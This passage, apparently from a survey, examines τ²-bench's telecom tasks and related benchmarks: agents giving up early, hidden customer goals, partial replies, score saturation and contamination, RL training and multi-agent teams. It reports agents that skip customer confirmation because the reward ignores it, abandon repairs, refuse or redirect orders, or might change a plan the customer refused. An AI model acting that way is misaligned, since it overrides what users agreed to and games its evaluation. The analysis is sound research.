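Some repairs also fail if the agent stops one step early. Resetting the carrier settings takes effect only after the phone restarts, so an agent that accepts "I've reset the settings" as proof of a repair leaves the phone broken. A messaging app may likewise need two permissions, one for storage and one for text messages. The policy describes tests for service, data speed and picture messages, so the agent can ask the customer to run the relevant one before it closes the case. The published results don't show how often agents skip this check.

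Later work gives more evidence of agents giving up. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which tests a method for checking an agent's decisions, describes giving up too early as the main failure in telecom. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports a related problem in how the model decides whether to continue troubleshooting or pass the customer to a human. The model could already look up a line and add data to it, but it lacked an ordered checklist for making that decision. Adding one to the prompt addressed the failure without changing the model's tool calls.

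Giving up early is only partly a failure of guidance, because an agent working alone can also stop before it has tried every repair. A customer could make this more likely, since each further check takes another exchange and John Smith is instructed to express frustration after the first suggestion that doesn't work. Comparing how often agents abandon the same tasks in default and no-user modes would show whether the customer has this effect. If the rates were similar, the fault would lie in how the agent applies the policy, which requires it to try every possible repair before transferring anyone.

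Evaluators already have a method for counting such failures. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which gives simulated customers emotions, adapts a language-model judge from τ²-bench to review each failed conversation. The judge receives the policy, the customer's instructions and every tool call. It labels each error, for example as a misread request, an early stop or an unjustified transfer, and records who made it, how serious it was and at which turn it happened. For telecom, the judge would also need labels for untested repairs and for requests that fit more than one phone function. Applying these labels at each stage of the cleaner comparison would link the lost points to particular mistakes.

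## What the agent has to find out: faults, goals and limits

At the start of a support call, the agent doesn't know the fault (what is wrong with the phone or the account), the goal (what the customer wants) or the limits (what the customer will refuse). The agent finds a fault by running a check or asking the customer to run one, and it learns a goal by listening or asking. A limit may stay hidden until the agent proposes something the customer doesn't want. Unless a benchmark's tasks hide goals and limits as well as faults, a high score isn't evidence that the agent can work out the customer's intent.

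### What the telecom tasks hide

In a telecom task, the databases contain the fault, while the simulated customer's scenario contains the goal and any limits. Barres and colleagues count "selective information hiding" among the advantages of giving users tools. A simulated customer can't reveal a fault it hasn't yet seen, but it could reveal its goal or limits at any time, despite the rule that it disclose information gradually.

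The customer names the complaint in the opening message, and there are only three possible complaints:

| Complaint | Faults that can cause it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| No service | Airplane mode, a loose or locked SIM card, wrong carrier settings, a suspended line | The status bar shows a signal |
| Mobile data | Mobile data or roaming turned off, Data Saver mode, a slow VPN, an old network mode, a used-up data allowance | A speed test shows "excellent" |
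| Picture messages | Missing app permissions, wrong carrier settings, Wi-Fi calling, a 2G connection | The messaging app can send a picture |

The 2,285 tasks combine faults in different ways, and each complaint covers about 760 tasks on average. After the first message, the agent therefore knows roughly what the customer wants but very little about what is wrong.

The standard for success varies with the customer's complaint. According to the policy, picture messages need mobile data, but at any speed, so a "good" connection is enough for them. The same connection is too slow for a customer who complains about mobile data.

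Some of the customer's instructions don't limit the agent's options. John Smith's mild frustration affects only his tone. The "hard" customer mistakenly fears that a restart will delete photos, and the agent should correct that belief rather than look for a repair that avoids the restart.

### The mobile-data scenario

A second published scenario also features John Smith, whose mobile data stops working or is very slow. He wants "excellent internet speed". He is at home in the United States and has no Wi-Fi. He will buy 2 GB of extra data if necessary, but he doesn't want to change his plan.

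The scenario doesn't mention the fault. Suppose he has used up his data allowance and his phone is also in Data Saver mode. The agent then has the following to find out:

| Hidden fact | Type | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The allowance is used up | Fault | The agent compares the line's data use with the plan's limit |
| Data Saver is on | Fault | The customer checks the phone's data restrictions |
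| He is at home | Clue that rules out roaming | The agent asks where he is |
| He wants "excellent" speed | Goal | He mentions it, or objects to a slower result |
| He will buy 2 GB | Limit | The agent asks how much data he wants to add |
| He won't change his plan | Limit | The agent offers him a larger plan |

The agent can see in the company's records that the customer has used up their data allowance. Under the policy, the customer can then add data or move to a larger plan. To add data, the agent must ask how much the customer wants and confirm the price. An agent that follows this procedure learns both limits even if it doesn't suspect they exist.

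The agent needs the customer's help with the rest. It asks him to run a speed test, which might now show "good". The agent has to recognise that something is still slowing the phone down and ask him to check for data restrictions. He finds that Data Saver is on and turns it off at the agent's request. When he runs the test again, it shows "excellent".

*Banking Data And Task Explorer*, the unofficial guide to the benchmark's code, describes a mobile-data task whose final assertions require an "excellent" speed test, so an agent that stops at "good" fails. The simulated customer decides when the conversation ends, and his instructions say that a "good" speed doesn't solve the problem. If he follows them, he tells the agent that the speed is still too low, and the agent learns the goal without asking. The agent fails if it dismisses his objection or transfers him to a human. It also fails if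 the customer wrongly accepts "good", an error that Kong and colleagues' rewritten guidelines are meant to prevent.

Changing the plan is a worse mistake because a larger plan could restore the connection and bring the speed test up to "excellent" while the customer pays for something he refused. Whether the agent loses the reward depends on what else the task checks. Task-specific assertions cover the tool for adding data, so an agent that changed the plan instead would probably fail a task in which the customer had used up his allowance. If the only faults were a slow VPN and Data Saver, an unnecessary plan change might go undetected.

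The 2 GB limit is an even weaker test, because the policy allows an agent to add at most 2 GB. An agent that always added the maximum without asking would do what this customer wanted.

### Conditional wishes in airline and retail

Customers in the single-control domains have more complicated wishes. In one airline scenario, Sophia Silva wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May. She will accept only the same flight she took on 10 May, but she doesn't know its number. She also wants to bring a second passenger, Kevin Smith, but if the total price is above $500, the agent should book only for her. She will pay only with a single travel certificate.

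If each seat costs $260, two seats come to $520, which is over Sophia's limit, so the correct booking has one passenger. If each seat costs $240, the correct booking has two. The policy permits either booking, so the right one depends only on what Sophia wants. An agent that booked both passengers at $520 would fail the database check.

A careful agent doesn't have to guess the $500 limit, because it must list the details and get the customer's explicit agreement before making a booking. If it includes the total price, Sophia has a chance to drop the second passenger. In retail, Ivan Hernandez also reveals his conditions during the procedure, asking to cancel the whole order only after the agent says it can't cancel the air purifier alone. These customers bring up many of their conditions themselves, but the agent must give them the opportunity and remember what they say.

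Some of the simulated users' wishes probably don't affect the score. Sophia wants an aisle seat and a middle seat together, but the policy's description of a reservation has no field for seat numbers, so an agent could ignore this preference and still produce the correct record.

Sophia can't look up her earlier flight, so the agent has to find it in her reservations. The agent also makes the booking. The task tests whether the agent can work out what she wants, but not whether it can guide her through an action.

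### How well telecom tests intent recovery

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) groups τ²-bench with τ-bench and UserBench and describes all three as emphasising "alignment with user intent". In its more precise descriptions of each benchmark, UserBench requires agents to clarify underspecified goals, while τ²-bench requires them to coordinate with a user who can act. An agent could coordinate well while knowing little about the customer's preferences.

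*UserBench* (2025) tests hidden goals more directly. Its simulated traveller first gives only basic trip details and a general requirement, such as a hotel or a flight. The traveller reveals a preference when the agent asks about a relevant aspect, or after a fixed number of turns without progress. The traveller states each preference indirectly, so the agent has to interpret it.

*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) withholds preferences from the simulated user so that it can't leak them. The simulated user makes requests from a prepared to-do list, and the agent has to infer the preferences that should shape its response. τ²-bench similarly withholds faults from the simulated user, but not goals.

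Other work that uses the telecom domain also treats it mainly as a test of procedure. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which studies how agents comply with policies, notes that user-side tools make workflow order especially visible. Kong and colleagues have separate guidelines for telecom because, they argue, airline and retail depend on information shared in conversation, such as booking codes and preferences, while telecom requires the customer to run diagnostic tools.

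One argument for the broader claim is that diagnosis and intent recovery use the same skills. In both, the agent must notice what it doesn't know, ask a clear question and use the answer. This is plausible, and evaluators could test it by comparing many agents' telecom scores with their UserBench scores. But a broken phone keeps giving the agent evidence that something is wrong, while an unmentioned preference may produce no sign until the agent has violated it.

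The telecom domain is therefore a good test of whether an agent can diagnose a fault through another person's observations, but it does little to test whether the agent can discover the user's goals. The agent usually hears the goal at the start, and the policy requires it to ask the questions that reveal the limits in the published scenario.

### When part of the customer's answer is lost

The simulated customers in these benchmarks usually answer a direct question fully. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agent receives only part of the answer. They split each of the customer's replies into sentences and replaced each sentence, with a probability of 0%, 20% or 40%, with "[inaudible]". They left the opening message intact.

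For example, a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and requests a refund to the original credit card. The agent might receive the return and refund requests but not the order number. The simulated customer still sees its complete message, so it responds as if it had been clear. This method changes only what reaches the agent, whereas instructing the customer to be vague, or simulating it with a weaker model, could also change the customer's knowledge and behavior.

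Bao and colleagues trained the small models Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B on τ²-bench's retail domain and on ToolWOZ, a benchmark of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The table shows the 4B model's retail success rates.

| Training | No sentences lost | 20% lost | 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
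| None | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| With complete replies | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| With 20% of sentences lost | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| With 40% of sentences lost | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The model trained on complete replies lost 12.7 points when 40% of the sentences were missing. Training on incomplete replies didn't make the model better at handling them. Mixing the three loss rates, or increasing the rate gradually, didn't clearly help either. The retail evaluation used only 34 tasks, each attempted three times, so small differences in the table mean little.

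Telling the agent to ask more questions also failed. On ToolWOZ, a prompt that warned the agent about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after a loss, but its success rate rose or fell by less than two points, depending on the model's training.

Bao and colleagues then took 150 ToolWOZ conversations that had apparently just lost a useful detail and continued each in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask the customer once to repeat it recovered 41% of this gain, but only 25% in the 105 conversations where a later audit confirmed that a required booking detail had been lost. Asking after every loss recovered 12%, and telling the agent which booking fields were missing recovered 14%.

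In retail, the agent was already good at recovering identifiers such as order numbers and email addresses. When one was missing, the agent asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of these gaps were filled, mostly because the customer repeated the detail. Missing identifiers accounted for only about one point of the 12.7-point loss.

One possible reason is that a missing order number stops the agent from calling a tool, whereas a missing condition such as "only if the refund can go to a gift card" doesn't. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't know which requirement was still open. They tested this by asking models to list the booking details that the customer hadn't yet provided. The 4B models flagged 62–65% of the missing details but also 53–58% of those they had received. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those it had received,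 so the problem may be much smaller in larger models. Bao and colleagues treat the figures as suggestive because some labels were wrong.

Training with complete replies made the 4B model more likely to act without the customer's confirmation, which matters for hidden limits because confirmation is when Sophia would object to a price above $500. When the customer's "yes" was missing, the untrained model asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%. After training, it went ahead in 78%. The reward depended only on the final database, so skipping the confirmation did not lower it.

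Bao and colleagues' training method, STAGPO, makes the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. The training then compares turns from different attempts in which the agent recorded the same situation. With 40% of sentences lost, the 2B model's success rate on ToolWOZ rose to 76.8% with STAGPO, compared with 72.0% with GRPO. In retail, the 4B model reached 42.7% with STAGPO and 39.2% with GRPO, but Bao and colleagues measured these scores on different numbers of tasks, and another method came within one point of STAGPO.

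The gain doesn't show that the agent understood the customer better, because the notes help training even if they are wrong, as long as the agent makes the same mistake in comparable situations. On ToolWOZ, a 2B model that wrote the same notes but used ordinary GRPO scored only 60.1%.

Bao and colleagues chose retail because its customers have no tools and can't complete the task for the agent, so success reflects the agent's actions. Their results therefore don't show how agents would cope with incomplete replies under dual control. In telecom, losing a reading should often matter less than losing a preference, because the customer can check the phone again to see that Data Saver is on, but no check will reveal that they don't want to change their plan. Evaluators could measure the difference by removing only readings from one set of conversations and only preferences from another.

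### Hidden goals and user action in one task

A task that tests intent recovery under dual control needs at least two customers with the same complaint and the same faults but different wishes. The correct final state must depend on those wishes, and some of the repair must be possible only for the customer. The telecom tools already allow a pair like this:

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
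| Opening complaint | Mobile data has stopped working | Mobile data has stopped working |
| Faults | Allowance used up, Data Saver on | Allowance used up, Data Saver on |
| Unstated wish | To keep the current plan | To stop running out of data every month |
| Correct action by the agent | Add 2 GB | Move the line to a larger plan |
| Necessary action by the customer | Turn off Data Saver | Turn off Data Saver |

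The assertions would have to check the plan and the added data as well as the connection. An agent that always added data would pass half of the tasks. If evaluators gave credit only for solving both tasks in a pair, this agent would score zero. An agent that chose between the two options at random would solve a quarter of the pairs.

This pair would still be fairly easy because the policy tells the agent to offer both options. A harder task would include a hidden limit that no rule prompts the agent to ask about. The telecom policy tells agents to have the customer turn off Wi-Fi calling if picture messages don't work, because Wi-Fi calling sometimes interferes with them. A customer with poor reception at home might depend on Wi-Fi calling. Suppose the fault is a missing app permission and Wi-Fi calling is harmless. An agent that tried every repair on the list would fix the picture messages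 but leave the customer unable to make calls at home. The final check would require that pictures can be sent and that Wi-Fi calling is still on.

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) comes close to this combination. The agent shares a goal with a person or a language model playing one, and the simulated users have knowledge and preferences that the agent doesn't see. To test both abilities in the strict sense, its tasks would also need steps that only the user can take and checks that depend on the hidden preferences. The banking domain later added to τ²-bench is another candidate, since its customers reveal information according to a script and can receive tools during the conversation.

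## How scores rose, and what training and extra agents changed

In June 2025, the best of the four models that Barres and colleagues tested solved about half of τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a page of independently measured scores, listed JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8% as of 23 November 2026. Each task in the standard set of 114 is worth 0.9 points, so the three models are effectively tied, each failing the equivalent of about one task.

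### Which scores can be compared

Much of the rise came early. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 95.8% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. The exact size of the improvement is hard to establish because evaluators use different models to simulate the customer and set different limits on call length.

| Agent | Telecom success | Model playing the customer | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
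| GPT-4.1 | 34% | GPT-4.1 | Barres and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.8% | GPT-4o mini | Kong and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.9% | GPT-4o mini | Kong and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | GPT-5.2 | Yang and Shi |

Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-4.1, an older model, by only 8 points in Kong and colleagues' tests but by 44 points in Yang and Shi's. Kong and colleagues ended each conversation after 50 turns, whereas Yang and Shi allowed 200 steps and set the model to a high level of reasoning. They also used different subsets of the tasks. Any of these differences, as well as the change of customer, could have contributed to the gap between the two results.

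*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-235B as the customer in every run, so its results can be compared with each other but not with those of other papers. *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 instead, allows 300 steps and reports only an average over the three domains, without a separate telecom score.

Sierra's 2026 corrections to the tasks probably explain little of the rise, since GPT-5's early score suggests that most of the improvement came before them. Sierra writes that the corrections cover all three domains, but according to *MAD-OPD* they cover only airline and retail, and telecom is still the original version.

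More reliable simulated customers may explain some of the rise in scores. In 2025, GPT-4.1 played the customer and ruined about 6% of the calls with critical errors. An agent can't score 99% at that error rate. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the model that plays its customer, but that model must make fewer such errors, or the agents must give it fewer opportunities to make them. The critical errors in 2025 were all premature transfer signals, which an agent can prevent by making the transfer without offering it first.

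### Why the scores are so high

The simplest explanation is that strong models can now guide a cooperative customer through repairs of this difficulty. A model that solves 99% of the tasks must be able to diagnose the faults and explain the steps. GPT-5.5 also did well with all seven customers in Jain and Sandhu's experiment, although some of the customers often broke their instructions.

Less cooperative customers may still make tasks harder for agents. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder tasks for the same three domains. A program samples varied sequences of tool calls, and a language model writes a customer's story and database records to fit each one. Another agent then attempts the task with partial hints, to check that it can be solved. Finally, the program makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative and adds misleading records, such as a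 fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. Gemini 3 Flash solved 82–94% of the original tasks but only 28–61% of the new ones. Because the tool sequences, records and customers all differ, the drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from guiding the customer.

The troubleshooting manual may also make telecom easy once a model can follow long instructions, because it covers the kinds of fault the agent will meet. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates how useful benchmarks remain, scores telecom 0.11 and airline 0.48 for resistance to saturation. It suggests that models can learn a procedural workflow as a pattern, while the airline tasks combine many constraints. However, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini couldn't apply the same manual reliably in 2025, failing a third to a half of the tasks even without a customer.

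Developers may also have trained their models on similar conversations, or on the benchmark itself. This would be easy, because the telecom tasks and their generator are public and the benchmark has an official set of training tasks. *CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) released 12,000 training conversations for interactive tool use and a 4-billion-parameter model tested on τ²-bench. Training on similar tasks is a legitimate way to teach a skill, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar kind of support.

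### How small models reach the top

The results of small models raise the serious possibility that models are already familiar with the benchmark. Yang and Shi ran a compressed version of Qwen3.5 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a laptop. It solved 94.7% of their telecom tasks, compared with 77.3% for GPT-5 mini, 34.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 32.7% for GPT-5 nano. In retail, the three closed models and a later build of the Qwen model all scored within 10 points of each other, so the telecom scores reflect something more specific than general customer-service ability.

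Yang and Shi say the small model's score is consistent with contamination, meaning the benchmark's tasks or solutions were in its training data, but that they couldn't test this. Legitimate training on tool use could produce the same pattern if it suited step-by-step troubleshooting.

How a study handles broken output can also inflate a small model's score. Qwen3.5 4B's score nearly halved when Yano and colleagues stopped discarding conversations that its broken output had ruined. In Yang and Shi's study, the same model succeeded in 142 of 150 telecom conversations. No conversations are missing from that total, so discarding doesn't explain the score. However, Yang and Shi reran conversations that ended in a technical error, and the second attempts may have helped.

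GLM-5.2 did equally well on the English tasks and Yano and colleagues' Japanese version, so its success can't depend on recognising the English wording. This is some evidence against simple memorisation, but a model that had learned the faults and repairs in English could still use them in Japanese, because they are the same in both versions. A better test would keep the number of steps and the cooperative customer but replace the phone with an unfamiliar device, such as a home heating controller, and give the agent a new manual. If small models scored just as well, familiarity with τ²-bench would be a poor explanation for their results.

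### How an agent learns from simulated calls

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that actions that led to a high reward become more likely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* describes a training task in a dual-control environment as

E = (g, π_SOP, A_tool, s₀, u),

where g is the user's goal, π_SOP is the domain policy, A_tool is the agent's set of tools, s₀ is the starting state and u is the simulated user. In John Smith's task, for example, g is a working signal, and s₀ includes the active airplane mode and the loose SIM card. One round of training works as follows:

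1. The program chooses a task and sets up its starting state.
2. The agent and the simulated user talk and call tools until the conversation ends or reaches its limit. They repeat the same task several times, which produces a group of conversations.
3. A checking program gives each conversation a reward, such as 1 if the phone is connected and 0 if it isn't.
4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the agent's model accordingly.
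5. The adjusted agent starts the next round, while the simulated user stays the same.

The comparison in step 4 uses GRPO, the method that Bao and colleagues also used. The advantage of conversation i, which determines how strongly the program encourages or discourages what the agent did, is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where R_i is the conversation's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of five attempts at John Smith's task succeed. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If all five attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from them.

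GRPO in its basic form applies the same advantage to everything the agent wrote in a conversation. If the agent asked for a pointless restart before finding the loose SIM card, and the conversation ended in success, training reinforces the restart too. The simulated user adds another source of error. If the agent asks for the right repair but the user ends the call too soon, training treats the conversation as a failure and makes that request less likely.

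*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) addresses the first problem by rewarding individual turns separately. Its analysis of recorded conversations supports giving no reward for tool calls that only read data and penalizing changes that aren't in the reference solution. Dual control would require a different scheme. In John Smith's call, the agent's only tool call is a lookup, and the customer makes both repairs. Rewarding only the agent's tool calls would give it no credit for asking for the right repair, so the rewards would have to connect each customer action to the request that prompted it.

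Training on long conversations also takes a lot of computation and memory. A language model compares each token, a word or part of a word, with earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* is mainly about reducing the memory this takes. Its method lowers peak memory from 28.1 to 22.5 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, it needs 25.5 gigabytes, while the standard method runs out of memory. Kong and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens in their training runs, so these tests don't cover the longest conversations.

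The same paper reports a training run in which the success rate rose from about 25% to 44%. It takes both figures from screenshots, and it covers only one run, with no other training method for comparison. More importantly, the run used the retail domain, where the simulated user has no tools. The result shows that the training system can work with a simulated user who only talks, but it gives no evidence on whether an agent can learn to guide one who also acts.

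### What training achieved in telecom

Kong and colleagues trained agents on all three domains and found that groups of attempts with identical rewards were a severe problem, because ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from them. Early in training on τ²-bench, all attempts received the same reward in 76% of groups for Qwen2.5 7B and 81% for Qwen3 4B.

Their method, InfoPO, adds a reward for obtaining useful information. After the customer or a tool replies, the program calculates how likely the agent's next action was, given that reply. It then replaces the reply with "No information found" and repeats the calculation for the same action. For an action of L tokens, the reward is

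r = (1/L) Σ [log p(token | with the reply) − log p(token | without the reply)],

where the sum runs over the action's tokens. Suppose the agent asks about the SIM card, and John Smith says that the phone doesn't recognise it. If this answer doubles the probability of every token in the agent's next request, to reseat the card, the reward for asking the question is log 2, or about 0.69. A question whose answer makes no difference to the agent's next action has a reward of zero.

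The program normalises this reward within the group and adds it to the advantage from the task's outcome:

A = A_outcome + β · g(s) · A_info, with g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T)).

s is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the group, and β and T are constants that Kong and colleagues set to 0.1 and 0.05 for τ²-bench. If all five attempts have the same outcome, s is 0 and g is 0.5. If only one succeeds, s is 0.4 and g is about 0.0003. So with pass-or-fail rewards, the information reward has almost no influence unless every attempt in a group has the same outcome.

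The table shows success rates before and after training, with GPT-4o mini as the customer.

| Domain | Qwen2.5 7B before | After InfoPO | Qwen3 4B before | After InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 14.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 15.6% |
| Retail | 13.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Airline | 7.5% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 10.0% |

Kong and colleagues report the trained Qwen2.5 model's airline score as 15.0% in their text but 16.3% in their table. The telecom gains are 3.7 and 5.0 points. Judging by the rounded scores, the test set probably had 40 telecom tasks with four attempts each, so the gains would be six and eight more successes out of 160, which could easily be due to chance. Another training method, RAGEN, reached 17.5% and 13.7% in telecom, so InfoPO's advantage over it is even smaller. A third method, UserRL, left both models slightly worse at telecom than before training.

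In τ²-bench conversations, the information reward averaged 0.38 for valid, non-repetitive actions and 0.02 for meaningless ones, such as repeated or invalid tool calls. But it wasn't enough without the reward for completing the task. When Kong and colleagues removed that reward, the Qwen2.5 model's telecom score fell to 11.2%, below its score before training.

A faulty simulated user affects both training and testing. Kong and colleagues used the error-prone GPT-4o mini as the customer throughout training because it was cheap. If the customer's errors make every attempt at a task fail, the agent can't learn from the outcomes. Switching the customer to GPT-4.1 at test time raised the trained Qwen2.5 model's average score by about 4 points, with no change to the agent. Training produced a comparable gain in some domains. Kong and colleagues didn't repeat the training with a better customer,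 so they couldn't measure how much the errors hurt learning.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* found a different obstacle in telecom, where about half of the conversations reached the step limit. It trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on pairs of better and worse responses from the agent's own earlier conversations, and gave the agent structured guidance drawn from them. The training and guidance together raised the average reward over all domains from 0.304 to 0.355, but the gain from training was mostly in airline and retail.

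When the customer ended the call instead and the agent had begun to act, its repairs passed 95–97% of the checks. The paper concludes that the agent needs to learn when to stop gathering information. This is plausible, but customers usually end the call because the phone works, so the pass rate is high partly because it covers mostly successful repairs.

None of these experiments explains how models came to solve 99% of the telecom tasks. Even after training, Kong and colleagues' agents failed more than 80% of them, and the companies behind the leading models start with stronger systems and far more training data.

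### Replacing one agent with a team

Developers can also try to improve an agent by dividing its work among several copies of the same model. In 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed that a team helps if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts if the single agent succeeds more often. They derived this rule from tasks without a user. Yang and Shi tested it on τ²-bench in October 2026, with six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations.

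Each team has three members. An orchestrator plans the work and is the only member that talks to the customer. A database agent makes all the tool calls, and a policy advisor answers questions about the rules. In telecom, the customer still operates the phone. GPT-5.2 played the customer in all the main tests. Each single agent and each team attempted 50 tasks per domain, with three attempts at each task.

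The single agent had no token limit, but Yang and Shi limited the team to four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's output tokens per conversation. For Gemini 3 Flash in telecom, the single agent wrote 7,242 tokens per conversation on average, and the team could write up to 35,816. When Yang and Shi capped one single agent in telecom at the 75th percentile, its score fell by 4 points.

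Across the 12 combinations of model and domain in the main analysis, the team scored a weighted average of 28 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44. The table gives the telecom results.

| Model | Single agent | Team | Difference in points | Team calls that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 | 45% |
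| GPT-5 mini | 77.3% | 66.0% | −11.3 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 10.7% | −80.7 | 68% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 94.7% | 23.3% | −71.3 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 95.3% | 33.3% | −62.0 | 33% |

Yang and Shi left the Qwen3.5 9B team out of their main analysis because the team failed some of their technical checks. They also left out Qwen3.5 4B because they lacked comparable results for it in the other two domains.

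Kim and colleagues' rule predicts that a team should help two of the models in telecom, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but both did worse with one. Without the token limit, the Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but typically wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. The GPT-5 nano team still did 10 points worse than the single agent. It transferred 120 of its 150 callers to a human, compared with 79 for the single agent, so the extra members made it more likely to give up.

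The largest losses came with models that did very well alone. Every call in which the Gemini 3 Flash team ran out of tokens failed, and only a third of its other calls succeeded. Yang and Shi didn't remove the token limit for this model or for Qwen3.5 4B, so they can't say how much of these losses would remain without it.

Yang and Shi also tested the other half of the rule, that teams lose more as the single agent gets stronger, but their data were too uncertain to show whether it holds. They judged each model's strength in one domain by its single-agent scores in the other two, because a lucky set of runs by the single agent raises its score and also makes the team's loss look larger. The table seems to support this half of the rule, but its comparison has that bias.

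In the airline domain, the GPT-5 nano team scored 10 points higher than the single agent when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the only clear gain for a team in the study. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, the team and the single agent did about equally well. The 7-point change between the two customers could be due to chance, and Yang and Shi didn't repeat the comparison in telecom.

The team also had a serious design fault. Only the database agent, not the orchestrator, saw the tool schemas, which give each tool's name and the information it requires. Across the 13 combinations that passed the technical checks, when the orchestrator ordered a change to the data, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only 25% of the time. About 13% of the orders named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or redirected 41%. The plan Yang and Shi had published in advance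 required 90% to go through unchanged. Showing the orchestrator the schemas raised the share to 72% in a trial of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the study with this correction.

Yang and Shi also gave a single agent the team's routine of planning and reviewing each step, under the same token limit as the team. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it solved 36% of the telecom tasks, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. With GPT-5 nano, the scores were 27%, 33% and 19%, in the same order. Planning and reviewing therefore don't account for most of the team's loss. The single agent could see its tools while it planned, so the cause is either the division of work or the missing schemas.

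Yang and Shi argue that teams of agents are poorly suited to conversations with users because the customer provides information one turn at a time, so the orchestrator can't divide up the task in advance. The results don't show that this problem gets worse when the customer also acts on the environment. For the four models that completed all three domains in the main analysis, the team's average loss was about 32 points in telecom and 36 in retail, where the customer has no tools.

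## Other benchmarks in which the user also acts

The strongest models now fail only about 1% of tasks in τ²-bench's telecom domain, so it can no longer separate them. Later benchmarks also have a user who acts, but in harder settings. In τ-Banking, the agent must search a bank's documents for tools and give some of them to the customer. τ-Voice turns τ²-bench's conversations into live phone calls. Collaborative Gym lets a person and an agent edit the same work at the same time, and DUMA-Bench tests whether an agent follows security rules under pressure. In several of these benchmarks, the user has much less to do than the phone owner in τ²-bench's telecom domain.

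### τ-Banking: finding a tool before handing it over

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced τ-Banking, a set of 97 tasks at the help desk of a fictional bank. The agent starts with 14 tools. It can learn of another 51 "discoverable" tools only from the bank's knowledge base, which contains 698 documents (about 195,000 tokens) on products, fees and internal procedures. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

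Some discoverable tools are for the agent, which unlocks and calls them itself. Others are for the customer, who would use them in something like the bank's app. The agent's instructions describe how to hand one over:

1. The customer asks for something, and the agent searches the knowledge base.
2. The agent finds a document that assigns this action to the customer and names the tool.
3. The agent gives the customer the tool by calling a special function with the tool's exact name.
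4. The agent explains what the tool does and which details to enter.
5. The customer calls the tool.

Suppose a customer thinks a purchase earned too few reward points, and a document requires customers to submit such disputes themselves. If the agent explains the procedure but never calls the special function that gives the customer the necessary tool, the customer cannot submit the dispute. The instructions forbid the agent from handing over extra tools just in case, because doing so changes the database's log, and the scoring program compares the final database with the correct one.

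In τ-Banking, the customer can use only the tools that the agent has found and handed over, whereas a telecom customer has every tool from the start. The banking agent can see more of the problem itself because it can query a single database of accounts, cards and transactions, so it relies less on the customer's reports than the telecom agent does.

### The scripted customer

GPT-5.2 plays the customer, following rules that link what the agent does to what the customer does next. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. These rules let the task writer decide exactly when a complication arises. The model generates the parts of the conversation that the rules don't cover. Two annotators checked 194 conversations and found critical errors by the customer in only four.

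In one published task, a simulated user named Yuki Nakamura wants to close her credit card because the annual fee is too high. Under her script, she must pay off her balance if the agent mentions it and accept a fee waiver if the agent offers one. She must not ask for a waiver, because she doesn't know it exists.

The agent has to find the bank's procedure for customers who want to leave. It checks for open disputes and pending replacement cards, then pays the $75 balance it finds from the customer's checking account. It then checks whether the bank has recently tried to keep her as a customer, asks why she is leaving and records the reason. Customers of two years or more who complain about the fee qualify for a one-year waiver. She opened the account three years ago, so the agent should offer the waiver and record it with the right expiry date, and it fails if it simply closes the card.

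Nakamura asks to close the card, though she would be happy to keep it without the fee. The agent can succeed without inferring this intent, because the procedure tells it to ask for her reason and specifies what to offer in response.

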